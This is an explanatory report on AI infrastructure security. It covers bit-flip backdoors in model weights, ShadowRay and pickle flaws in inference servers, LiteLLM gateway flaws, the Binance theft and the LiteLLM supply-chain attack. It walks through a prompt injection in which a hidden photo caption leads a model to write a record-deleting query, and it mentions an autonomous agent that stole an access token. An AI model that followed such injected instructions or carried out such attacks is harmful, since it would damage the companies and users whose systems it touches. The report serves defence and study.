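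Reloading the model from disk removes the flipped bits, along with the evidence of tampering. Roy and colleagues point out that an auditor who loads a fresh copy will inspect a clean model. An engineer who suspects tampering should therefore save the contents of memory before restarting anything. Testing the model every minute on a few photos with known answers would expose a collapse in accuracy, but not a backdoor like OneFlip's.

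These attacks on weights depend on the attacker sharing a machine with the victim, so giving each customer a separate machine prevents them. The cost depends on how much capacity sits idle, and a service that needs a quarter of a card would have to pay for all of it. Nvidia's partitioning feature, which gives each customer separate memory channels on a shared card, also blocks the GPUHammer attack between customers.

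Where sharing is unavoidable, the operating system can avoid storing weights in memory pages that have weak cells. In Roy and colleagues' test, this reduced ROBBIN's success rate to that of its trigger alone and restored normal accuracy. But 7.1% to 60.9% of pages had weak cells, depending on the memory module, so on the worst module the defence would prevent the model from using more than half the memory.

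Newer hardware may help more than any of these measures. The GPUThor attack failed on the newer cards the researchers tried and on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which is used in the server cards that run many large language models. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because better technique alone increased the number of weak bits found on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in little more than a year.

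### Attacks outside the laboratory

TechRadar reports no known case of anyone using Rowhammer in a real attack. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*, while a serious flaw in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000. This suggests that Google considered the danger small. Rowhammer attacks are easier to miss than most, though, because a restart erases the flipped bits and a company may blame a strange decision on an ordinary fault. Still, an attacker who can already run programs on the same machine as the model usually has easier options, such as stealing a password or exploiting an unpatched library.

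## Training clusters and inference servers open to a network

Rowhammer works only for an attacker who can already run programs on the machine that holds the model. On many training clusters and inference servers, anyone with a network connection could do this, because the software linking the machines ran any code it received.

### Why one model needs many processes

The photo service's classifier fits on one graphics card, but a language model that also reads captions may not. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for a card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The inference server therefore splits the weights across two or more cards and runs a worker process for each. Another process accepts requests from the website. A scheduler groups them into batches and sends the workers messages about what to compute next.

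Training the same model takes far more memory. The Adam optimiser stores two running averages for every weight, in addition to the weight and its gradient. At four bytes per number, these take up 1,120 gigabytes, enough to fill fourteen such cards before any photos are loaded. Companies also tend to train several copies of a model at once on different batches, and the copies have to combine their gradients after every step.

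Ray, an open-source framework from Anyscale, is a popular way to manage these processes. It turns a group of machines into a cluster. An engineer submits a job, which is a command plus any files it needs, and Ray finds machines with free processors and runs the job there. The machines also exchange data, results and regular signals that they are still working. The *Security* page of Ray's documentation warns that anybody who can reach Ray's services can run any code on the cluster, and that Ray does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and a malware installation.

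An intruder who can run commands gains different things on the two kinds of system.

| | Training cluster | Inference server |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Mines cryptocurrency on expensive cards | Does the same, which slows users' answers |
| Weights | Copies finished and half-trained models | Copies the model in service |
| Training data | Copies or alters it | Usually finds none |
| Users' conversations | Finds them only if the company trains on them | Reads them as the server processes them |
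| Control over answers | Plants a backdoor that stays in the weights | Changes answers while the access lasts |
| Passwords and keys | Takes those that jobs use for storage and databases | Takes those that the server uses for other services |

### ShadowRay

In 2023, researchers at the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI, along with Sierra Haex, reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray never checked who was submitting a job. Bishop Fox (2023) advised users to keep their clusters on isolated networks.

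Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company did not consider the fifth flaw a vulnerability, or even a bug. Ray is designed to run code sent from other machines, so anyone who can reach the job interface can already run code. Protection has to come from the network around the cluster. Anyscale also worried that a built-in password would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect the network's security. It still promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

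In March 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running programs, reported a campaign against open clusters and named it ShadowRay. The earliest trace dated from 5 September 2023, before the flaw became public. Most of the affected clusters contained cryptocurrency miners or hidden connections that let the attackers return. The attackers could also reach production databases, private keys, and tokens (secret strings that work like passwords) for accounts at OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and Hugging Face. Someone with a stolen Hugging Face token can replace the models a company has published, and so attack everyone who downloads them.

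Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters and estimated that the machines might be worth almost a billion dollars. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 315 affected hosts that month. The two counts are compatible, since one open host can control many machines. The billion-dollar estimate is less reliable. At the highest cloud price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year per machine, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the attackers earned.

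Oligo replied to Anyscale that many users did not know they were supposed to provide the protection. Industry experts Oligo spoke to had never heard of the job interface. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, encouraged people to let the dashboard accept connections from any network. The flaw's public record was labelled "disputed" because Anyscale contested it. Many scanners skip disputed entries, so a company could check its software diligently and never see a warning. Anyscale responded with a tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster.

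Attackers were still using the same opening in November 2025, according to *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's second report (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). A new group submitted jobs and used Ray's scheduler to place one on every machine in a cluster. Their miners used about 60% of the processors, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue, and shut down rival gangs' miners. The attackers then used captured clusters to search for other open ones. GitLab removed the account that supplied their programs on 5 November, but by 10 November they were using GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they had a new account within two hours.

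One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines. Another server exposed 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand in 2024. The number of real targets is smaller but unknown, because some of these servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

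Three days after that report, Anyscale announced the authentication it had promised two years earlier. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a single token that every request to the cluster must carry. The feature arrived in Ray 2.52.0 but was off by default. The security company VulnCheck recorded that default as a separate flaw, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

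According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns tokens on by default for clusters on one machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. In version 2.59, if an engineer starts a cluster from the command line on a machine that has no token yet, Ray prints a warning but still runs the cluster without one. OSV's entry for the original flaw, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), was still labeled disputed in August 2026.

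Anyscale's argument is sound for a cluster on an isolated network, but a related flaw showed how hard that isolation is to achieve. Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where outsiders can't connect to it directly. Ray rejected requests that seemed to come from a web browser, but a malicious page open in the developer's Firefox or Safari could bypass this check and submit a job to Ray from the same laptop, inside the trusted zone.

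*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) reports that Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw in November 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of exploited flaws on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. Saglam also recommends tokens, since a web page cannot read or guess them.

### A flaw that spread from one inference server to the next

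Ray has to accept code because its purpose is to run it. Inference servers need to receive only data, such as the text of a request, but several accepted messages that could contain code.

Oligo found the first case in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack's processes exchanged messages through ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that decodes each message with pickle, which can run commands as it rebuilds an object. Llama Stack used that function on a connection that was open to the network and had no password, so a stranger could run code on the server by sending it a message.

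Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. In a November 2025 report, it traced some cases to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular open-source inference server, begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The other projects may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

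The table combines Oligo's account with version details from DigiconAsia, a technology news site.

| Project | CVE number | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data (October 2024) |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default (May 2025), but the old engine stayed vulnerable |
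| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Began checking that the sender holds a secret key, in version 0.18.2 (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format (June 2025) |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Not fixed |
| SGLang | None | Fixed only in part |

Meta and Modular removed the cause by no longer using pickle on these messages. NVIDIA's check blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an intruder who has taken over one worker process would have the key and could presumably still attack the others. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Only some clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use, and a connection is vulnerable to this attack only if the receiving program uses pickle on the messages.

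SGLang's security problems grew in 2026. Foxxe Labs' *Critical AI Security Vulnerabilities Expose Major Platforms to DNS Attacks* lists two more pickle flaws in it, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, both rated 9.8 for severity and still unfixed in March. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes six vulnerabilities in a notice reposted on the site Note as *SGLang contains six different vulnerabilities*. One of them gets past SGLang's safer pickle reader, which relies on a block-list and so has the same weakness as Hydra's. When CERT/CC wrote the notice, it had tried and failed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers, who had released no patches.

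On 8 November 2026, an attacker used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to take over an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have seen users' requests as the server processed them. From that server, the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. NEAR AI patched the flaw and replaced the affected passwords and keys. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) gives no CVE number, so the flaw may not involve pickle.

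The requests at risk included those in NEAR AI's confidential mode, which uses special hardware to hide memory contents from the machine's operator. The hardware does not hide requests from SGLang, which has to read them to answer them, so an intruder who controls SGLang can read them too.

### The same mistake without copying

Copied code is fairly easy to search for, but the same flaw can also recur in projects whose code differs. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied such flaws. LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning program, let a user enter the location of an adapter (a small set of additional weights) on a web page, then opened the file with PyTorch's unsafe loader. Another program, ms-swift, had the same fault, but its web page built a command that started a separate training program, which then opened the file. Because no function on the web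 page calls the loader directly, a tool that follows function calls could miss the connection.

To find out how common such repeats are, Dong and colleagues collected 688 AI infrastructure projects from GitHub and 251 publicly disclosed flaws, which affected 18 projects. Public descriptions explained what triggers 232 of the flaws, and the researchers grouped these by the job the faulty code was doing and the type of mistake.

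| Recurring flaw | Flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Servers that fetch any address an attacker supplies | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialisation when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

These four groups contain 49 of the 232 flaws, about a fifth. The same mistakes recur, but these counts don't show how many of the 688 projects have them, because researchers examine the most popular software most closely.

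The researchers also built InfraScope, a set of three AI agents that uses a known flaw in one project to find similar flaws in others. The first agent works out what triggers the flaw, the second looks for parts of another project that do a similar job, and the third tries to confirm each suspected flaw with a working test. Given 8 known flaws and 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found slightly more real flaws with the same starting information but processed over seven times as many tokens. Including a separate case study, InfraScope found more than 20 previously unreported flaws. Developers have acknowledged 11, and four have CVE numbers. Attackers can run the same kind of search, so once a flaw in one inference server becomes public, the makers of similar servers have little time to check their own.

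### Faults that appear when requests overlap

An attacker may not need to break into an inference server, because the way these servers save work can create faults that let one customer's requests disturb another's.

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each new token it uses results that it computed for all the earlier ones. The server stores these results in memory, in the KV cache. If 100 people use a chatbot whose standing instructions are 2,000 tokens long, the server can process the instructions once and share the results, saving 198,000 tokens of processing. It also runs many requests in one batch and reuses memory as requests start, finish or are cancelled. If it matches stored results to the wrong text, one person's answer may continue from someone else's conversation.

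Ordinary fuzzing with malformed inputs rarely finds such faults because every request is valid and the server may not crash. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that varies the timing instead. Each test is a schedule of requests, cancellations and disconnections. GRIEF runs it on a live server and monitors delays, answers and cache use. It keeps the schedules that cause unusual behaviour and alters them by shifting events in time, adding or removing events, or joining two schedules.

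A changed answer doesn't prove a fault, since rounding alone can tip the choice between two nearly tied tokens. GRIEF therefore replays the schedule under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It computes

Δ = ln *p*(new token) − ln *p*(original token),

using the probabilities from the replay. If they are 0.48 and 0.47, Δ is 0.02, and GRIEF puts the difference down to rounding. If they are 0.95 and 0.001, Δ is 6.9. A clean run would almost never have produced the original token, so something else must have interfered with it.

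Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model with half a billion weights. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed, and two CVE numbers so far. Their breakdown by type covers only 13 of the 15.

| Type of fault | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request's stored results affect another's answer | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows or stalls others | 4 | 2 |
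| The server crashes or stops responding | 2 | 1 |

In one case of the first type, the answer to one request stated as fact a value that came from a different request. In a vLLM case of the second type, one unusual but permitted request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first token, and then stalled them completely. At that rate, a normal wait of a fifth of a second would become four and a half minutes. An SGLang server crashed when certain valid requests, some using adapters and some not, arrived together while its cache was nearly full. It kept answering other requests for a while before it failed, so the cause was hard to find from its logs.

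In all these cases, the attacker is an ordinary customer with no special access. But the study used artificial prompts, a tiny model and schedules designed to cause faults, so it doesn't show how often they occur on a busy commercial server.

### Private networks, authentication and plain data

The first step in protecting a training cluster is to take it off the public internet. The photo service can set Ray's dashboard to accept connections only from the same machine or a private network, and have its engineers connect through an encrypted tunnel, which is slightly less convenient. Ray does not isolate jobs from one another, so teams that shouldn't see each other's work need separate clusters, which leave more machines idle.

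Tokens protect the cluster if someone misconfigures the network, but they are weaker than individual accounts. Everyone shares one token, which never expires and gives full control. Anyone who can eavesdrop on an unencrypted connection can copy it, and engineers have to distribute it to every machine. Red Hat builds network isolation, authentication and access control into every Ray cluster that users create on its OpenShift AI platform. This helps prevent the failure behind ShadowRay, where users left such protections out.

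Inference servers can avoid the pickle flaw altogether by using a data-only format such as JSON or msgpack, but developers then have to rewrite any code that sends complicated objects. Ray can't switch completely because its users want to send it code. If an inference server still uses pickle between its processes, the company should require a key for each message and keep those connections on a private network.

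None of these measures stops a customer with a valid account from exploiting the faults that GRIEF found. Installing updates promptly helps once the developers have a fix. A company can run especially sensitive requests on a dedicated server, but it then loses the savings from sharing.

The photo service can also limit what an intruder gains. Its training cluster needs the photos and somewhere to save the weights, but not the password to the customer database or a token that can publish models. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown addresses would make the cluster nearly useless for mining, because the miners Oligo found must stay connected to a central server.

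## Gateways and agent frameworks that turn outputs into actions

An inference server returns a number or some text, and other programs decide what happens next. In the photo service, a few lines of code compare the score with the threshold, then send the photo to the public site or to a folder only moderators can open. An attacker could use the unprotected threshold page to change a decision without touching the model, but there are other ways to do this.

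The table follows one banned photo, which the model would score at 0.93 for "block" in every row.

| What the attacker changes | What the code then does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finds that 0.93 is above 0.8 | Refused |
| The threshold, from 0.8 to 0.95 | Finds that 0.93 is below 0.95 | Published |
| Which of the model's two scores the code reads | Takes the "allow" score, 0.07, for the "block" score | Published |
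| The destination for refused photos | Refuses the photo and copies it to the public folder | Published |
| The time limit for an answer, from two seconds to zero | Gives up before the score arrives and follows its rule for slow answers, which is to publish | Published |

Testing the model's accuracy would reveal none of these changes. The company could instead upload a few banned test photos every hour and check from outside whether they appear on the site. At least one should score just above 0.8, because a photo that scores 0.99 would still be refused after the threshold moved to 0.95. The company can also have the inference server log its raw scores on another machine and compare them with what the site published. That would catch an attacker who changed a rule for ten minutes and then changed it back.

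Language models lengthen the path from output to action, because their output can be a database query or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a particular function, such as one that deletes an account. Agent frameworks are programs that let a model choose and use tools.

### What a gateway holds

Suppose the photo service uses one model provider for captions, a second for translations and a third for users' appeals. Each provider issues a key, and anyone who has the key can use the model at the company's expense. Many companies put a gateway between their programs and the providers. It stores all the keys, controls which employees and programs may use each model, and passes along every request and answer.

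A thief who takes over the gateway gets all three keys and can read the traffic, whereas a thief who breaks into the translation program when there is no gateway gets only one key. The Hacker News (2026) adds that in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway from the company BerriAI, the thief would also get the secrets that decrypt the gateway's stored credentials.

According to FoxxeLabs' *Critical LiteLLM Vulnerability Chain Rated CVSS 9.9*, an intruder who controls LiteLLM can also rewrite responses on their way to an AI agent and forge tool calls. For example, the provider's model might answer "block" and the photo service receive "allow", while the provider's own records would still show "block".

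Gateways are still useful because they let a company cancel a departing employee's access in one place or cap spending across all providers. But the gateway's permission checks have to work, and in 2026 several of LiteLLM's did not.

### LiteLLM's missing permission checks

LiteLLM can connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some tools run as programs on the gateway's own machine, so their settings include the command that starts them. LiteLLM had two functions for testing a tool before saving it, and both ran whatever command the settings contained. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42271*, these functions required a valid key but did not check the user's role. An employee with the most limited kind of account could therefore run any command on the gateway.

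The maintainers' advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-v4p8-mg3p-g94g* (2026), dates from 25 April. The fixed version lets only administrators use the two functions. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, stressed that an attacker needed a valid key. But the security company Horizon3.ai later confirmed that a second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could remove that need, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. The second flaw was in Starlette, a library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, and Starlette 1.0.1 fixes it.

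CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of exploited flaws in June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security found no details of the attacks and found no confirmation that the attackers were also using the Starlette flaw.

On 13 October, the security company Check Point published two more flaws. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was another missing role check, on the function that changes the gateway's settings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) lists ways an ordinary user could exploit it, including loading their own code into the gateway and replacing an administrator's password.

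The second, CVE-2026-59823, was a server-side request forgery flaw, like the one in vLLM's fetcher. A user could make LiteLLM send its requests to a server of the user's choice instead of the provider's. Those requests carry the provider's key, so the server's owner would receive it. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the two flaws severity scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10. The lower score understates the risk to a company that spends heavily on models, because a stolen key works from anywhere until someone cancels it.

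Check Point advised upgrading LiteLLM to version 1.83.9, but by October that upgrade was no longer enough. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* had already described three flaws that together let someone with a default account become an administrator and then run code. One let users create keys with permissions they did not have, and another let them edit the role in their own record. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) recorded a further request forgery flaw, which was not known to have been exploited by 1 December.

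| Flaw | What an ordinary account holder could gain | Fixed in LiteLLM version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Control of the settings, and through them the server | 1.83.0 according to OSV, 1.83.9 according to Check Point |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | The providers' keys | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217 | An administrator's role, then commands on the server | 1.83.14 |
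| CVE-2026-84377 | Confidential data, through forged requests | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2, among others |

None of these mistakes is specific to AI. Christopher Jess of the software security company Black Duck told Infosecurity Magazine that the October flaws were "familiar application security failures". An automatic test could log in with the account that has the fewest permissions, try every administrative function and report any that worked. Someone would have to add each new function to the test, but that is little work to protect software that holds all of a company's keys.

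A company that suspects an intrusion should replace its keys as well as upgrade, because an attacker may still be able to use keys copied before the upgrade. It should also check whether its other products contain LiteLLM, since TechRadar notes that many platforms include it. These flaws are separate from the corrupted LiteLLM packages that attackers published in March 2026.

### A code checker that ran the code

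Langflow is a tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. Developers can add their own Python code, which a Langflow function checks for validity. That function ran the code without a proper sandbox, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the server (CVE-2025-3248). A program can check code safely by parsing it, which means reading its structure without running it.

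Cashdollar (2026), in *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, found that attackers were exploiting Langflow in July 2026 to build a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that take orders from one controller. Cashdollar works for Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites. The attackers made each Langflow server download a new variant of Gafgyt, an old family of programs that flood other machines with traffic. The variant's only function is to send four kinds of flood, so it does not mine cryptocurrency or look for other victims.

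These attackers wanted network capacity rather than the processors that the ShadowRay attackers were after, and AI servers have plenty of both. Cashdollar adds that teams often set up experimental tools like Langflow without the firewalls that protect the rest of the company, and that cloud servers tend to have broad permission to make outbound connections. Akamai doesn't say how many servers were hijacked, so the botnet could be small.

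The program cannot survive a restart, so restarting the server should remove it, but the attackers can reinstall it until someone upgrades Langflow. Even before the upgrade, blocking outgoing connections to unknown addresses stops both the download and the attackers' commands. The same block would cripple ShadowRay's miners. Developers would have to list the outside services their experiments use, which is a nuisance when the experiments change every week.

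### Flaws that need the model to act

An attacker could exploit LiteLLM's and Langflow's flaws just as well with no model connected, because the request goes straight to the faulty function. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (May 2026), Ma, Rong and colleagues separated such ordinary flaws from those that an attacker can exploit only through something a language model does.

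A search of three public databases found 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components. Five security researchers read the flaws' descriptions, demonstrations and fixes, and judged 2,772 of them unrelated to language models. Of the other 116, 75 were ordinary flaws in the software around a model and 41 needed the model to act. Those 41 are 1.4% of all the flaws found, though the researchers left out doubtful cases.

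The second kind works because software treats a model's output as if a programmer had written it. Suppose the photo service lets moderators ask questions in plain English, and a language model turns each question into a database query.

1. An attacker uploads a photo with an instruction hidden in its caption.
2. A moderator asks about that day's uploads. The model reads the caption, follows the instruction and writes a query that deletes the attacker's record of past violations.
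3. The program passes the query to the database without checking it.
4. The database runs it, because the program's account has permission to delete records.

Step 2 is a prompt injection, which the company can't reliably prevent, but it can fix steps 3 and 4, which happen in ordinary software. If it gave the program a read-only account, an attacker could do much less with the same caption. Moderators would then need a separate page to delete anything.

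Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 flaws by what the software did with the output. They also tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws, pairing each of five tools with each of four language models. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack and left the normal functions working. The last column pools the results of all 20 pairings.

| What the software does with the model's output | Example | Flaws | Successful repairs |
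|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or a formula | LangChain's calculator for word problems | 20 | 34% |
| Runs it as a database query | LlamaIndex | 7 | 12% |
| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's settings | A server that converts files to Markdown | 7 | 10% |
| Displays it as part of a web page | ChuanhuChatGPT | 4 | 8% |
| Splits it into fields for another program | vLLM's reader of tool calls | 3 | 55% |

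Averaged over the pairings, the tools repaired 25.8% of these flaws, compared with 36.6% of the 75 ordinary ones. The best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Stronger models have come out since, so current tools probably do better. The last two rows are based on very few flaws.

The gap between the two kinds of flaw may also be smaller than it looks. The odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for flaws that needed the model, but only 22% lower once the researchers adjusted for tool, programming language, severity and year together. They give no margin of error for the 22% figure.

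The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left a way in. Other patches closed the hole but broke something else. For example, LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, sent model-written queries straight to SQLite, a small database program. SQLite's "attach" command can create files, so a malicious query could write to the server's disk. One AI tool's patch rejected any query containing certain dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries, such as those that mention a column with "attach" in its name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured SQLite to block the action itself, however the query was worded.

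An AI tool's patch for ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, failed for a different reason. The program displayed web code from the model without cleaning it, so a malicious answer could run a script in the reader's browser. The patch cleaned messages at one point in the program, but some messages took a different route. The developers instead cleaned everything at the point of display. In both cases, the sound repair was in the last program to handle the output, where no wording or route could get around it.

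Ma and colleagues rated 51.2% of the flaws that depend on the model as critical, a higher share than for ordinary flaws. The difference is 15.5 points in their abstract but 28.8 in the body of the paper, so its size is uncertain. Part of it is probably because nearly half of the flaws that depend on the model let an attacker run code, which gets a high severity score whatever the cause.

### The theft from Binance

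On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean state group. Binance's initial findings, published on 3 November, describe a campaign of nearly five months that involved one of the company's own AI tools.

According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

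In September they approached another engineer through a job site, held fake interviews and sent a coding assignment that contained malware. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Binance as saying its security software did not detect the malware. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of these computers had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers deployed their own container, which reached the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets.

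The published accounts don't explain how the attackers used the AI tool to attack the engineers. They may have tricked a model into sending a harmful command, or the tool may have had access to the engineers' computers that anyone using it could exploit. The first would belong with Ma and colleagues' 41 flaws and the second with the 75. ITPro mentions a flaw in the tool, but the statement it quotes refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) and ITPro say the attackers took over the two engineers' wallets. The Block says they took over the engineers' devices, which fits better with their finding a deployment permission there.

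In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool installed a malicious fake version of Homebrew, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). Someone installing any other program that way could have made the same mistake, so the article supports a weaker claim than its headline, which blames employees who were "vibe coding", or letting AI write their code.

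Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, from the poisoned installer to the overly broad deployment permission, and says "None of it required a model". Security experts cited by Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, believe that North Korean hackers do use AI to research targets and deceive people. Both can be right, since AI may have made the fake recruiters cheaper or more convincing without being necessary. The published facts support Segal's narrower point. Fake recruiters and stolen permissions are old methods, but Segal calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do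 with a victim's own AI tools.

The tool's role is harder to judge, because the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the others some other way. The deployment permission was probably more important. Without it, the attackers would have had three engineers' computers but no direct way to reach the signing service.

That service resembles the photo service's threshold code. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. The keys that authorise transfers apparently stayed in Binance's system, and the attackers got the system to use them on transfers they chose. According to NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack*, five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, and the last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56.

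Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, and tightened the controls on devices and on the wallet service. It has kept some other measures private. An independent limit on how much can be withdrawn in an hour would address the signing problem more directly, regardless of who gave the order or which tool they used, but honest customers making large withdrawals would sometimes have to wait for a person to approve them.

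## Compromised software packages

The Binance engineer chose to install Homebrew but got a tampered copy. But much of the software inside a company is installed without anyone choosing it, because the programs that build its systems download other people's code automatically.

Python developers share their libraries as packages, mostly through a public site called the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can open an account and publish. Suppose the photo service's programmers list an agent framework among the packages they need. The framework has its own list, which includes the gateway LiteLLM. The photo service therefore depends on LiteLLM indirectly, although nobody there may have heard of it. The installer, usually a program called pip, follows these lists and downloads every package it finds on them.

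Each entry in a package's dependency list can restrict the version. "Exactly 1.80.0" gives the same version every time, while "1.80 or later" gives the newest one available that day. Library developers tend to prefer the looser condition, because pip cannot install two packages together if they require different versions of a third. Many companies also have a build server that rebuilds their programs from scratch after every change, so a new version on PyPI can be running inside a company a few minutes after it appears.

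Publishing is often automatic too. A project's build server tests the code, packages it and uploads it to PyPI with a token. A traditional token works until someone revokes it, and anyone who has it can publish under the project's name.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's build server ran Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software flaws. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the server downloaded the latest version of Trivy each time without verifying a checksum.

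*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, traces the attack to late February 2026, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured build script at Trivy and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some access survived. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so projects that requested an older release by one of those labels got the malicious code instead.

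Scanners need to read much of the machine they run on, and Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing credentials. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer blame three things: all the build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there permanently, and Trivy was not pinned to a specific version. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented TeamPCP from getting the credentials.

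Accounts differ on how the malicious versions reached PyPI. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports the security company CloudSEK's view that the attack passed from Trivy through LiteLLM's build system into the release. Dholakia and Jaffer believe that the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded the packages to PyPI themselves. Their account fits better with the company FutureSearch's finding that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no release or tag matching the malicious versions.

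### Why one version ran whenever Python started

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They had hidden their code in the file that runs the gateway, so developers who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models were not affected.

Version 1.82.8, released thirteen minutes later, added a file whose name ended in ".pth". Python reads all such files in its packages folder every time it starts. They normally list other places to look for packages, but they can also contain a line of code, which Python runs. The malware therefore ran whenever anyone started a Python program in an environment with this version installed, even if the program had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

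According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the code then gathered cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, the history of typed commands and the keys engineers use to log in to other machines. It encrypted all this and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. On a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to copy every secret the cluster held and install a back door on each machine.

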